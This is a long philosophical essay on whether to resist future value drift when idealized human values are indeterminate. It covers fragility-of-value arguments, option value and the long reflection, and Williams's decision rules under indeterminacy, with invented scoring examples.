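People who fear that AIs will have the wrong values often appeal to fragility. Carlsmith asks what prevents the same argument from applying to other humans. Classical utilitarians tend to think like negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and even belong to the same blogging communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it to be empty. The classical utilitarians might then disagree about which pleasure is best, with each group regarding the others' pleasures as nearly worthless. Ordinary selfishness leads to the same problem, since Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

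Someone who thought value was fragile enough would have to distrust even their own later self, since any small accident might change their values slightly. They would conclude that the future could be good only if their present self controlled it. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it lacks even the trust in human hearts that Yudkowsky retains. He says it is not Yudkowsky's view, and he doesn't hold it himself. He points out that some common assumptions lead to it unless we add others, such as that humans would largely agree after reflection.

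If *r* is very small, the future our descendants would choose is unacceptable, but the ideal future under the idealization at one end of *V* is also unacceptable under the one at the other end. In the running case, B's ideal would be worthless by A's standards, and nothing would be acceptable by both. People who rely on the shared-ground reply therefore can't strengthen their case for resisting drift by claiming that value is as fragile as possible.

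Carlsmith suggests being wary of judging agents by how much we would like the universe they would create as all-powerful dictators, though he thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips even by that standard. He also points out that human societies have never depended on everyone having exactly the same values. Checks and balances mean that we don't have to rely on what other people would do with unlimited power. In the model, dividing power may keep *r* from becoming very small, because nobody can push the future all the way to their own extreme.

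But Carlsmith does not think dividing power is enough. If one group of agents wants paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, a balance of power between them will produce only office supplies. Some of the agents with power have to care about something better. Similarly, a thousand rival groups of producers might check one another's ambitions forever without any of them making room for bliss or contact with reality.

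### How good a future has to be

The size of *r* also depends on how demanding we are. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use a scale on which extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. They call a future mostly great if it is worth more than 0.5 and near-best if more than 0.9. A moral view is "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if a wide range does.

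They argue that most plausible views are fussy. One reason is that the value of a future may be more like a product than a sum. For instance, a world might be free and varied but lack happiness, and its freedom and variety might not make up for that. In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each given a random score between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has an average score of 0.73 but is worth only about 0.03. If value works like this, drift could destroy most of it by eroding a single factor.

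Another reason is that, on some views, value increases in proportion to the resources that people use well. On those views, a flourishing civilization that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because it would leave all the other reachable galaxies unused.

These arguments make *r* small if only near-best futures are acceptable. In the running case, the mixed world's invented scores were 100 under Idealization A and 70 under Idealization B. If these are percentages of the best feasible value, the mixed world is mostly great under both idealizations but not near-best under B. With a standard of 90 per cent, none of the three worlds would be acceptable under both. A standard below 20 per cent would be too lenient, because the output world scores 20 under A and would count as acceptable. The reply works best with a standard between these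 two that makes the mixed world acceptable under both idealizations and the output world unacceptable under both.

There are good grounds for choosing a standard in this middle range. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren, because our own world without its suffering might be worth no more than that. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and very happily without war or environmental destruction. By their definition, this world is worth less than 0.5 only if we should trade it for a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. Many people would refuse that gamble, and anyone who consistently did so would have to consider the common-sense utopia at least half as good as the best feasible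 future.

Existing moral agreement is also more useful if the goal is a good future rather than a near-best one. Forethought imagines two moral views that each list improvements in order of priority. Both lists begin with improvements such as curing easily curable diseases and ending extreme poverty. Eventually they reach a point where pursuing a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other. People who want only a good future may never have to reach that point.

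Nobody has measured *r*, though *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* tries to study fragility formally by assuming a guaranteed similarity between human and AI value functions. *r* seems likely to be larger than *w* if we require only a future with a good deal of happiness, freedom and contact with reality. But it may well be smaller than *w* if we require a near-best future and our descendants have the technology to pursue their values to extremes. The shared-ground reply is therefore a much stronger argument for avoiding the complete loss of these goods than for aiming at any particular ideal.

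### Drift that corrects mistakes or brings people together

So far, the model has assumed that values start at the centre of *V* and can only move away from it, but our actual attitudes may be somewhere else. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the spread of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that even the victims often did not see these things as wrong. They think we are living through a moral catastrophe today, and that people with very different moral views could agree on this, although some would point to the treatment of animals and others to abortion or the loss of faith. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, preserving present values could preserve terrible mistakes. The dangers they list include both keeping the values of the early twenty-first century and letting values drift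 into worthlessness.

Suppose that *w* is 0.5, *r* is 1.5, and acting on our present attitudes would lead to a future at −1.2. At least one of our idealizations rejects this future, so if we stopped all change, we would never reach the shared ground. One step of 0.5 in the right direction would take us to −0.7, which every idealization accepts. The shared-ground reply therefore does not support resisting all change, and sometimes even random drift would help.

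But random drift is a poor way to correct mistakes. On a line, the step is as likely to take us to −1.7 as to −0.7, and with more dimensions a random step is more likely to lead away from the centre than towards it. Yudkowsky argues that changing for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that only human brains contain ours. Competition isn't random, but it moves values towards whichever ones spread. Someone who worries about present mistakes has more reason to encourage reflection than to welcome drift.

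Drift might also bring people together, which in the model would mean that our descendants' idealizations were less spread out than ours. Suppose that *w* is 1 for us but only 0.25 for them. Their shared ground then has a length of 2.5, compared with 1.0 for ours. The ground common to both generations cannot be larger than ours, but it survives more drift. It stays intact until *d* is 0.75 and disappears at 1.75, whereas with equal spreads it would start to shrink at once and disappear at 1.0. Convergence among our descendants therefore makes it easier for the generations to agree, but it does not help us if they converge on something we reject, as the producers have.

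Forethought gives reasons for caution about taking past moral progress as a sign that later generations will converge on something better. Liberal values may have spread in a single wave that could have gone differently, for example if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. They may also have suited industrial economies, or helped countries to trade and avoid war, and these pressures might not last. Much past progress also came about because mistreated groups protested and organized, and some mistreated groups, such as chickens, can't do that.

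People can sometimes find more common ground without changing their values. Forethought calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use of those resources on one view is nearly worthless on the other. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Groups could also divide up space, so that one fills the Milky Way with a common-sense utopia and another uses the remaining galaxies to maximize total wellbeing.

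Agreements of this kind could limit the damage from drift. The producers have no objection to happiness, and they would presumably give up some territory for enough extra output, but someone has to offer them the trade. If even a small minority still cared about bliss and contact with reality, and had something to trade, they might secure a mixed world in one part of the universe. But if competition had eliminated everyone who cared about these things, the producers would have no reason to leave room for them.

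## Deciding whether to keep options open

Someone who cannot choose between Idealization A and Idealization B still has a reason to preserve the concern for both bliss and contact with reality. The other main reply to the equal-standing argument builds on this reason. It holds that we should avoid irreversible steps when our idealized values are indeterminate, and that letting values drift may be such a step.

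The reply uses the idea of option value from environmental economics. But economists developed that idea to deal with ignorance, and their argument may not carry over to indeterminacy.

### Why waiting can pay

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year examine decisions such as whether to develop a tract of wild land. Developed land cannot become wild again, but wild land can still be developed later. People do not yet know how valuable the wild land will be, but they will know more before they next decide. Comparing only the average benefits of the two uses undervalues leaving the land wild, because it ignores the chance to decide later with better information.

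The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for now and clearing it for farmland later is worth 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, committing now to keep the forest permanently is worth 190 on average. Someone who waits to find out can keep the forest if it contains the information and clear it if it does not, which is worth 230 on average. The extra 40 comes entirely from being able to clear the forest if it does not contain the information.

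In the general version that Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out, θ is whatever we do not yet know, *B*(0, θ) is the later benefit of land that is still wild, and *B*(1, θ) is the later benefit of developed land. The option value of leaving the land wild now is

E[max{*B*(0, θ), *B*(1, θ)}] − max{E[*B*(0, θ)], E[*B*(1, θ)]},

where E means the average over the possible values of θ. The first term is what we can expect if we choose after learning θ, and the second is what we can expect if we choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative, since a person who has learned something can always ignore it. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk.

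According to Henry's irreversibility effect, a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. People seem to behave this way in practice. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for the effect in an experiment that presented the earlier choice as a portfolio decision and the later one as an investment decision.

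Unlike a forest, which stays in place while a government decides what to do with it, values keep drifting while we deliberate. The OECD chapter discusses a similar complication with global warming. Waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible. Keeping our options open about values therefore takes effort. We can call this effort holding, which means preventing both unguided drift and permanent commitments while people go on reflecting.

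### When there may be nothing to learn

Fisher points out that the option to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something by waiting. If no news about the forest ever arrived, waiting would leave the averages unchanged, and the decision maker could do no better than 190.

Indeterminacy creates a puzzle for anyone who uses option value to argue against drift. If there is no fact about whether A or B is our idealized ranking, a thousand years of thought cannot reveal one, so the reason for waiting seems to disappear.

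We could still learn ordinary facts, such as whether people tire of experience machines or whether a certain law would slow drift, and every admissible idealization could use them. But these facts would not tell us whether to put bliss or contact with reality first. There are still three ways to argue that waiting is worthwhile.

One is to point out that we are not sure our idealized values are indeterminate. The evidence on convergence is weak in both directions, so there is some chance that a fact exists which reflection would find. To that extent we are in the same position as the owner of the forest. The argument is sound, but it is only as strong as that chance, and it gives no reason to wait to someone who is convinced that there is no such fact. Lukas Gloor gives a reason to think the chance is low. He observes that extra time, information and clever advisers do not change what it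 is like to consider what to value. People in ideal conditions might still have to make one judgment call after another, without any answer ever seeming correct.

Another argument for waiting is that people may partly create their values by choosing, so our later choices could make our values determinate. We would then be waiting to decide on our values rather than to discover them. But if choosing A would make A our standard, we could choose it now and avoid the downsides of waiting. Defenders of keeping options open therefore need to explain why a later choice would be better. They can say that it would be better informed or that more people could take part in it. Gloor thinks people should stay open-minded while they have an incomplete grasp of their options, and nobody today has a good grasp of the lives that future technology will make possible. This justifies waiting until we understand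 the options, but not waiting indefinitely.

The last argument is that A and B may disagree about which future is best and still agree that holding is better than unguided drift. This applies the shared-ground reply to a policy instead of a future. It does not require us to learn or decide anything, and it does not depend on option value in the economists' sense, so it avoids the puzzle. However, it works only if drift looks bad under every admissible idealization.

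### Scores for the running case

The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the three arguments work. The four futures differ slightly from the worlds compared earlier.

| Future | What life is like | Score under A | Score under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | People understand the universe deeply but seldom enjoy themselves. | 10 | 2 |
| *b* | People live in bliss but know little about the world around them. | 2 | 10 |
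| *m* (compromise) | People are fairly happy and understand their world fairly well. | 6 | 6 |
| *z* (drifted) | Producers are mildly content and know only what their jobs require. | 1 | 3 |

Holding lowers our score by 1 point, whatever happens afterwards. If reflection settles on A, we choose *a* and get 9 by A's standard after that deduction. If it settles on B, we choose *b* and get 9 by B's standard. If it settles on neither, we take the compromise late and get 5 by both standards.

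By these scores, holding is better than drift whether or not reflection settles on a standard. If it does, holding scores 9 by that standard, while drift scores only 1 or 3. If it does not, holding scores 5 under both idealizations, which is still more than drift scores under either.

Holding does less well against taking the compromise now, which is worth 6 under both. If *s* is the chance that reflection settles on a standard, holding is worth 9*s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 + 4*s*, which is more than 6 only if *s* is greater than 1/4. Someone who is nearly certain that reflection won't settle on a standard should therefore take the compromise now, if it is available.

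These sums score the outcome using the standard that reflection settles on. That is reasonable if we discover a fact by reflecting, because then the other idealization was never really ours. It is harder to justify if we settle the matter by choosing, since A and B were both admissible when the wait began. By A's standard, *b* is worth only 2 points, so holding that ends in *b* is worth 1. If the choice is equally likely to go either way, holding is worth 9 by A's standard in half of the cases where we choose and 1 in the other half, an average of 5. It is also worth 5 if we never choose. The same is true by B's standard, so holding has an expected value of 5 on either idealization, however likely we are to choose. This is better than drift but worse than the compromise, so in this example the hope of *creating* determinate values never justifies turning down a compromise we could have today.

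Whether the process is fair to both idealizations also matters. If people were certain to choose *a* in the end, holding would be worth only 1 by B's standard, and B would rank the drifted future higher. When people are certain to make a choice eventually, B ranks holding above drift only if the chance that they choose *a* is below three-quarters. Someone who proposes a period of reflection but expects to control its outcome cannot claim that every admissible idealization supports the proposal.

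The agreement against drift also depends on what drift produces. Suppose the producers' work requires them to understand the universe, so that the drifted future is worth 7 points under A but still only 3 under B. If nothing settles, holding is worth 5 under both, so drift is better under A and holding is better under B. We would then need a rule for choosing when admissible idealizations rank the options differently. This version is plausible, since any advanced economy probably needs a good deal of accurate knowledge.

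### A reason against lock-in too

Someone who already prefers *a* may want to make it permanent before drift can threaten it. This would avoid the one-point loss from keeping options open, leaving us with 10 points instead of 9 if A turned out to be our standard, but with 2 instead of 9 if B did. Option value is therefore also a reason not to lock in present values, and people who oppose drift because they think we already know what matters cannot rely on it.

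Making even the compromise permanent could be a mistake, because we would lose *a* and *b* for good. But if people living in the compromise could go on reflecting and later change their arrangements, choosing it now would keep our options open, and we would probably give up little by doing so.

*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on whether we have the right to decide for future people, makes a similar case for openness. It compares an architect, who fixes a structure for the future, with a gardener, who tends the soil without knowing what will bloom. If people in the nineteenth century could have imposed their idea of a good life on us, we might still have their gender roles and colonial hierarchies. The essay also imagines descendants who think the best life is spent in a digital pod with an artificial companion, and asks whether preventing this would protect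 something valuable or merely interfere.

B might approve of the pods and A would not, so our idealized values give us no determinate reason to forbid them, but also no reason to let everyone enter pods that nobody can leave. A gardener could let some people try the pods while making sure that others stay outside and that anyone inside can come out.

We can keep the future open without leaving every decision to whoever comes next. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay is better than action only if we expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action to become more beneficial. If competition has already turned our descendants into producers, they may have more options than we do, but they will use all of them to increase output. By our standards, those options would be lost. The argument from option value therefore supports preserving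 people who can still care about bliss and contact with reality, as well as the resources they would need. Someone who thinks that later generations have a *right* to choose may want to keep options open for producers too, but that is a separate moral claim.

### Proposals for buying time

The most ambitious proposal is the long reflection. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a period in which humanity works out how best to realize its long-term potential. Its best-known supporters, the philosopher Toby Ord and MacAskill, think humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to an acceptable level, and then take its time before doing anything ambitious and irreversible with the universe's resources. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which humanity has secured its potential and is free to consider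 which of many possible futures it truly wants.

Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Ord suggests centuries or more. The same forum entry attributes longer estimates to others, including tens of thousands of years to the philosopher Hilary Greaves and her colleagues, and perhaps a million years to MacAskill. Ordinary life would continue in the meantime. People could still do things that were clearly good or fairly minor, and would avoid only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes.

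The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposes separating deliberation, through which people become who they want to be, from competition, which pushes them to become whoever can win. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted. But they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, because growth might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano suggests that instead of stopping, they let AI systems earn money and defend them, provided that the systems are competent and really act on their behalf. Alice and Bob could then think at their own pace, and later tell their systems how to use what they had gained.

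This proposal addresses competition, the cause of drift in the running case. If people could compete without changing what they cared about, selection would have less effect on their values. Christiano warns that badly designed AI could increase that effect if the best way to compete were to empower systems that value competition for its own sake.

Nesov, whose *Value Deathism* supplied the first premise of the equal-standing argument, hopes for philosophical progress that would let people judge in detail whether a particular direction of drift is desirable. He thinks we should make that progress before we allow drift to go far, and that we might come to understand drift without first undergoing it. He grants that people do not know their own values well enough to say much about very unfamiliar situations, so he does not claim that all drift would be bad.

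Gloor's proposal is about how to reflect once there is time. He separates the environment for reflection, such as the advisers and experiments available to a person, from the strategy the person follows in it. A conservative strategy protects some existing convictions, and an open-minded one puts off forming convictions while the person learns. Gloor thinks both extremes are unwise for almost everyone. An open-minded strategy also has to become more conservative towards the end to produce an answer, and he does not think there is one correct moment for the change. A society could use different strategies for different values, treating its opposition to cruelty as a conviction while leaving the ranking of bliss and contact with reality open for centuries.

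### Learning only by drifting

Both the forest example and Nesov's proposal assume that we can learn while keeping our options open. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this independent learning, because the information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. But Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment yields new information. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms.

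Hanson's comparison with planning all future computers in 1960 suggests that changes in values may be like this. Perhaps nobody can understand a way of life from the outside, so a civilization that keeps its values fixed for a million years will know no more about the alternatives than it did at the start.

This is a serious difficulty for the strictest form of holding. The natural remedy is to let small groups try new ways of living while others keep their old values and watch. Approval from the people who have changed is weak evidence that the change was good, but the observers can ask them what they now notice that they missed before. Even small trials are a kind of drift, and the new values could spread if they made a group more competitive. The trials would be safe only if the participants could not easily outgrow or conquer everyone else, which is another reason to separate deliberation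 from competition.

### Power over descendants

Holding also prevents later people from doing things they might want to do. C. S. Lewis raises this worry in *The Abolition of Man*, which Carlsmith discusses at length. Lewis argues that whenever humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. He imagines a generation that can give its descendants whatever values it likes. A few "conditioners" would then rule over everyone who came after them, and later generations would be weaker than any before, even with wonderful machines.

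Lewis believes in an objective moral order, which he calls the Tao. Teachers who submit to it can pass on what they received, as old birds teach young birds to fly. Conditioners who think values are only natural phenomena are more like poultry-keepers, who shape young birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The objection therefore applies to people who accept something like idealizing subjectivism. Lewis would say that if they hold drift back, they impose nothing higher than their own preferences on their descendants.

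Carlsmith replies that Lewis has too broad a notion of tyranny. Suppose someone creates a person who loves joy, knowing that this person will use a powerful machine to produce joy and not paperclips. The person can still think about what to do and act on their own reasons. They would be no freer if blind natural processes had produced them with the same brain and machine. Earlier people can therefore influence what later people want without making them less free to act on it.

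Carlsmith also asks what would happen if everyone alive declined to influence the future. Chance, natural selection and the side effects of people's actions would then determine its values, along with anyone who influenced it anyway. He sees no reason to treat these influences as more legitimate in principle, though he agrees that leaving things to them is often wise. In the running case, doing so would mean that competition determines the future's values. Ordinary parents who doubt the Tao would also fail Lewis's standard, since young children do not yet have settled values for their parents to respect.

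These replies show that some ways of influencing later values are not tyranny, but others may still be unacceptable. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Carlsmith thinks it matters whether people consent to an influence, understand it and can refuse it, and whether it works through argument or direct changes to their brains. By these tests, a rule against permanent commitments is much easier to defend than a programme for giving every child the same opinions.

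The length of the holding period still raises a problem of consent. At four generations per century, a million years would bind 40,000 generations, nearly all of whom would have had no say in the original decision. If they could not end the period, it would itself be a form of lock-in, but if ending it were easy, a single impatient generation might do so. A reasonable compromise would make ending it difficult but possible, much as many constitutions allow amendments only with unusually broad support. Later people would then have more power than they would under a permanent settlement or in a world already shaped by drift.

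### The costs of delay

Supporters of holding sometimes write as if it would sacrifice almost nothing. Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the value at stake. At that rate, a million-year delay would lose a thousandth of the total, or 0.01 points on the ten-point scale used above. Holding would then be better than an immediate compromise as long as the chance of discovering our standard was above 1 in 400. The assumed loss of 1 point would correspond to a delay of a hundred million years.

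But the guess covers only the resources lost by starting late. Delay can also mean missing a chance to compromise. Christiano points out that Alice and Bob might gladly agree to respect each other's interests while neither knows who will become more powerful. Once one of them is far ahead, that person has less reason to agree, so the compromise may no longer be available after a long wait. People who favour holding would do well to make a provisional agreement early and leave the details for later, although Christiano thinks even a quick compromise would be hard to reach without distorting the deliberation that follows.

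Keeping options open may also require the kind of decision it is meant to postpone. According to the forum entry, critics of the long reflection say that humanity could hardly eliminate nearly all existential risk without making large, irreversible decisions about matters such as space settlement and global government. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* examines whether humanity could reach such a period at all. If a world government had to enforce the pause, its founders would already have made one of the most important choices the pause was supposed to leave open. This objection is strongest against a single worldwide pause and weaker against smaller steps that people can take before they have eliminated other risks, such as refusing to make certain commitments permanent.

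Hanson worries that a civilization determined to prevent drift would have to stay quiet, perhaps not settling other stars for a billion years. He would rather accept some drift. Nesov agrees that people might never make the progress he hopes for and would then have stifled the future for nothing. But he thinks it would be premature to give up after ten years when there may be a billion available. Trying for a century would be a much longer attempt and still use very little of that time.

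### Drift during deliberation

Even if people are safe from competition, their values may change in ways that reflection does not justify. Wei Dai, a writer on philosophy and AI who has debated the point with Christiano, suspects that competition has helped keep human reasoning sound. In his account, the habits of reasoning that Europeans developed during the Enlightenment spread largely because societies that adopted them became richer or conquered others. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might change at random during a long reflection, as clothing fashions do, because people adopt beliefs partly to show which group they belong to.

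Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses the loss at about 20 per cent, half of it from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither has much evidence for his figure. Christiano argues that careful deliberators could replace some of the discipline of competition by looking for choices that would make them lose to rivals and asking whether they still endorse them. He also suggests allowing safer kinds of competition, for example between states that try to be good places to live. Still, he calls competition an important check on our thinking and finds the prospect of removing it frightening.

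If Dai is right, the earlier comparison was too favourable to holding, because we assumed that holding would never lead to the drifted future. Suppose it might, and the drifted future has its original scores of 1 and 3. If reflection never settles on a standard, holding is still better than immediate drift under both idealizations as long as the chance of ending in the drifted future is below two-thirds. But if that chance is one half, holding is worse than an immediate compromise under both, even if reflection is certain to discover our standard whenever it doesn't end in the drifted future. The less we trust people to deliberate well, the more reason we have to agree on a decent compromise early and keep it open to revision.

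## Choosing a rule when each small drift seems acceptable

Suppose the producers' work requires them to understand the universe. Idealization A then ranks their world above the compromise, while Idealization B ranks it below. Our idealized values therefore don't settle whether to resist drift, and the plausible rules for choosing in such cases give different answers.

### Alpha and the Cabinet

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (J. Robert G. Williams, 2014) introduces the problem with an imaginary machine, the Cabinet. A man named Alpha goes in, the machine disrupts his body and mind, and someone named Omega comes out. There is no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment of about $100 that will pay Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, so he wants to invest if he will be Omega and to spend the money on a last party if he will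 not. In Williams's figures, if they are the same person, investing is worth 100 and refusing is worth 10; if they are not, investing is worth −100 and refusing is worth −90.

Alpha cannot average these figures. He already knows everything that will happen in the Cabinet, and he has no probabilities to average with, because neither answer is the true one. If the machine simply gave him a 50 per cent chance of survival, he could average them. Investing would then be worth 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest.

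A and B put us in a similar position. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, argues more generally that choosing between conflicting values is a case of choosing under indeterminacy.

### Three rules

The top-choice rule allows an option only if at least one idealization ranks it best. The unanimity rule forbids an option only if every idealization ranks the same alternative above it. The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest score is highest. The table applies these rules to the invented scores for the running case, using the version in which the producers understand the universe.

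| Future | Score under A | Score under B | Top-choice rule | Unanimity rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (understanding) | 10 | 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| *b* (bliss) | 2 | 10 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| *m* (compromise) | 6 | 6 | Forbidden | Allowed | Required |
| *z* (drifted) | 7 | 3 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

When the drifted future scored only 1 under A, all three rules forbade it, because the compromise was better under both idealizations. If it scores 7 under A, the top-choice and worst-case rules still forbid it, so people who accept either rule must resist drift. People who accept the unanimity rule may resist drift but don't have to.

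### The top-choice rule

Williams takes this rule from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, who calls it Caprice. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams defends a similar rule for moral choices, under which an option is permissible unless it is determinately impermissible. He argues that nobody can criticize an option the rule permits while staying neutral on the unsettled question. If we choose *a*, only someone who sides with B can say we chose wrongly. But a neutral critic can object to the drifted future, since both A and B rank something else higher.

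A neutral critic can object to the compromise for the same reason, and Williams accepts this consequence. In his example, there is no fact about whether a patient is alive or dead. Doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or none. The expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead, so the rule forbids the cheap one. If there were a fact and the doctors just didn't know it, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge.

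Forbidding compromise seems too strict for a society. The argument from neutral criticism assumes that each idealization requires the best available future. If A and B required only an acceptable future, as they do in the shared-ground reply, nobody could criticize the compromise without taking sides.

We might also make the compromise permissible by adding an idealization that gives A and B equal weight. It would score *a*, *b* and *m* at 6 and the drifted future at 5, so the compromise would tie for first. The drifted future would remain forbidden, because no weighting of A against B puts it first. But we can't assume that *V*, the set of our admissible idealizations, contains this middle view. Williams thinks it would be ad hoc to add intermediate views just because the extremes are admissible.

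The rule also has trouble with waiting. Williams reports a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which the broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars to decide five minutes later. Alpha expects to choose arbitrarily then, which gives him only an even chance of choosing correctly, whether or not he is Omega. Deciding now therefore seems better than taking the money to wait. Similarly, a free wait followed by an arbitrary choice between *a* and *b* would be worth 6 under each idealization, while the better option under each would be worth 10 if chosen immediately.

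One of Williams's replies is that Alpha can assume he will act rationally later. If we suppose he is Omega, he will invest, and if we suppose he is not, he will refuse, so waiting looks good either way. This reply is less convincing for a whole civilization, because waiting is acceptable by A's standards only on the assumption that later people will choose *a*, and by B's only on the assumption that they will choose *b*. Those people may have changed their minds about both.

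### The unanimity rule

The unanimity rule allows compromise and needs only rankings, so we don't have to compare a point under A with a point under B. It also requires the least commitment on matters our values leave unsettled.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a related test for AI systems that can change their users' preferences. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences a user could come to have. They warn that doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

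Unlike the unanimity rule, their test gives doing nothing a special status. If we applied the test to A and B and counted letting drift run as doing nothing, only the drifted future would pass, because A ranks *b* and *m* below that future and B ranks *a* below it. If we already lived in the compromise and counted staying there as doing nothing, only the compromise would pass. So anyone who uses this test to defend drift has to explain why drift should be the baseline.

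The unanimity rule is less permissive than it first appears. Suppose people could choose an arrangement with a three-quarters chance of leading to *a* and a one-quarter chance of leading to *b*. Its expected score is 8 under A and 4 under B, which is higher than the drifted future's score under both. Resisting drift without knowing the outcome may be like choosing such an arrangement, so even the unanimity rule could require it. But such an arrangement beats drift under both idealizations only if the chance of *a* is between five-eighths and seven-eighths.

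### The worst-case rule

The worst-case rule protects us from a future that would be terrible by a standard with as good a claim to be ours as any other. Williams describes a rule of this kind from the philosopher Isaac Levi and suggests that we could see it as a way to avoid recklessness. Levi, however, applies it only to options that have already passed the top-choice test. In our example, that test would exclude the compromise and leave *a* and *b* tied at 2. We have to drop that test to get the result in the table.

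Without the compromise, the rule would, surprisingly, require us to let drift run, because *a* and *b* each have a lowest score of 2 and the drifted future has a lowest score of 3. The rule also depends on how we compare scores across idealizations. If we multiplied all B's scores by three, B would rank the futures exactly as before, but the drifted future would have the highest minimum, 7, even with the compromise available. An eccentric member of *V* could also decide the matter for everyone by giving very low scores to futures that the others like.

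These problems make the unanimity rule the safest of the three. Its drawback is that when A and B disagree about drift, indeterminacy can turn "we must resist" into "we may resist".

There may still be a reason to resist drift. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams imagines that you have promised to bring a bird something blue, and can bring either a blue spoon or a fork whose color is on the border between blue and green. Nobody can neutrally condemn you for bringing the fork, but he thinks a moral agent would bring the spoon, because that reliably keeps the promise. If a score of 5 makes a future acceptable, the compromise is acceptable under both idealizations, while the drifted future is acceptable only under A. By the same reasoning, a conscientious person would have a reason to choose the compromise even though drift was permissible.

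Williams also considers a view on which truth comes in degrees and we should choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. If most of *V* resembled A, this view might favour *a*. But we would need a principled way to measure how much of *V* supports each option, and counting its members is not enough.

### When small steps add up

A series of permissible choices can lead to an impermissible result. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers him half his money back to cancel the deal. The top-choice rule allows Alpha to accept, since accepting is best if he is not Omega. But he has then lost half his money for nothing. In Williams's figures, he ends up with 5 or −95, when he could have had 10 or −90 by refusing at the start.

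Drift can have the same structure. In the line model, let the spread of idealizations, *w*, be 1, and let values move by 0.2 in the same direction every generation. All of a generation's idealizations accept futures up to 0.5 from its centre, so they all accept the next generation's shift of 0.2. The first generation's idealizations all accept the result after two generations, but only some accept it after three to twelve. After 13 generations the distance is 2.6, and they all reject the result. At four generations per century, 13 generations take just over three hundred years.

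Random steps would typically take 169 generations, or more than four thousand years, to move values as far, so the problem is most urgent where competition keeps pushing values in the same direction.

If each generation considers only the next step, the top-choice and unanimity rules may allow the whole series. Suppose each idealization ranks futures higher the closer they are to it. The idealizations in the direction of the drift will then rank each step above staying put, so these two rules permit each generation to take it. The worst-case rule would forbid the first step, because it leads away from the idealization at the opposite end. But if each step also made people a little richer, that gain might outweigh the loss, and then the worst-case rule would allow the steps too.

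Williams suggests that each time Alpha acts, he cross out every answer to the question that would make that act wrong. His next act must then be right on at least one remaining answer. If he invests, he crosses out the view that he is not Omega, so he can no longer accept the refund. In the line model, each generation would cross out the idealizations on which the latest result is unacceptable. After 12 steps, only the idealizations between 0.9 and 1 would remain, and a thirteenth step would be unacceptable on all of them.

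This gives people a last possible stopping point, but only if every generation uses the record that the first one began. If each generation started over with its own idealizations, it would have nothing to cross out, because all those idealizations accept a shift of 0.2.

Williams's model may also explain why it is hard to stop accepting small changes. He imagines showing someone 99 borderline colour patches in a row, from reddish to orange, and asking whether each is red. In a simple version of the model, a person who has called the first 90 red has a nine-in-ten chance of calling the next one red. If she saw that patch first, the chance would be nine in a hundred. Williams admits that real people may behave differently. Still, a generation that has accepted many small changes may find it similarly hard to explain why it should refuse the next.

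### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, raises the same difficulty for a single person. A man wears a device with settings from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is excruciating. Each week he can try all the settings, and then he must decide whether to move up by one. If he does, he gets $10,000 but can never permanently go back. He cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one. Yet he would rather stay at 0 than end up in agony with $10 million.

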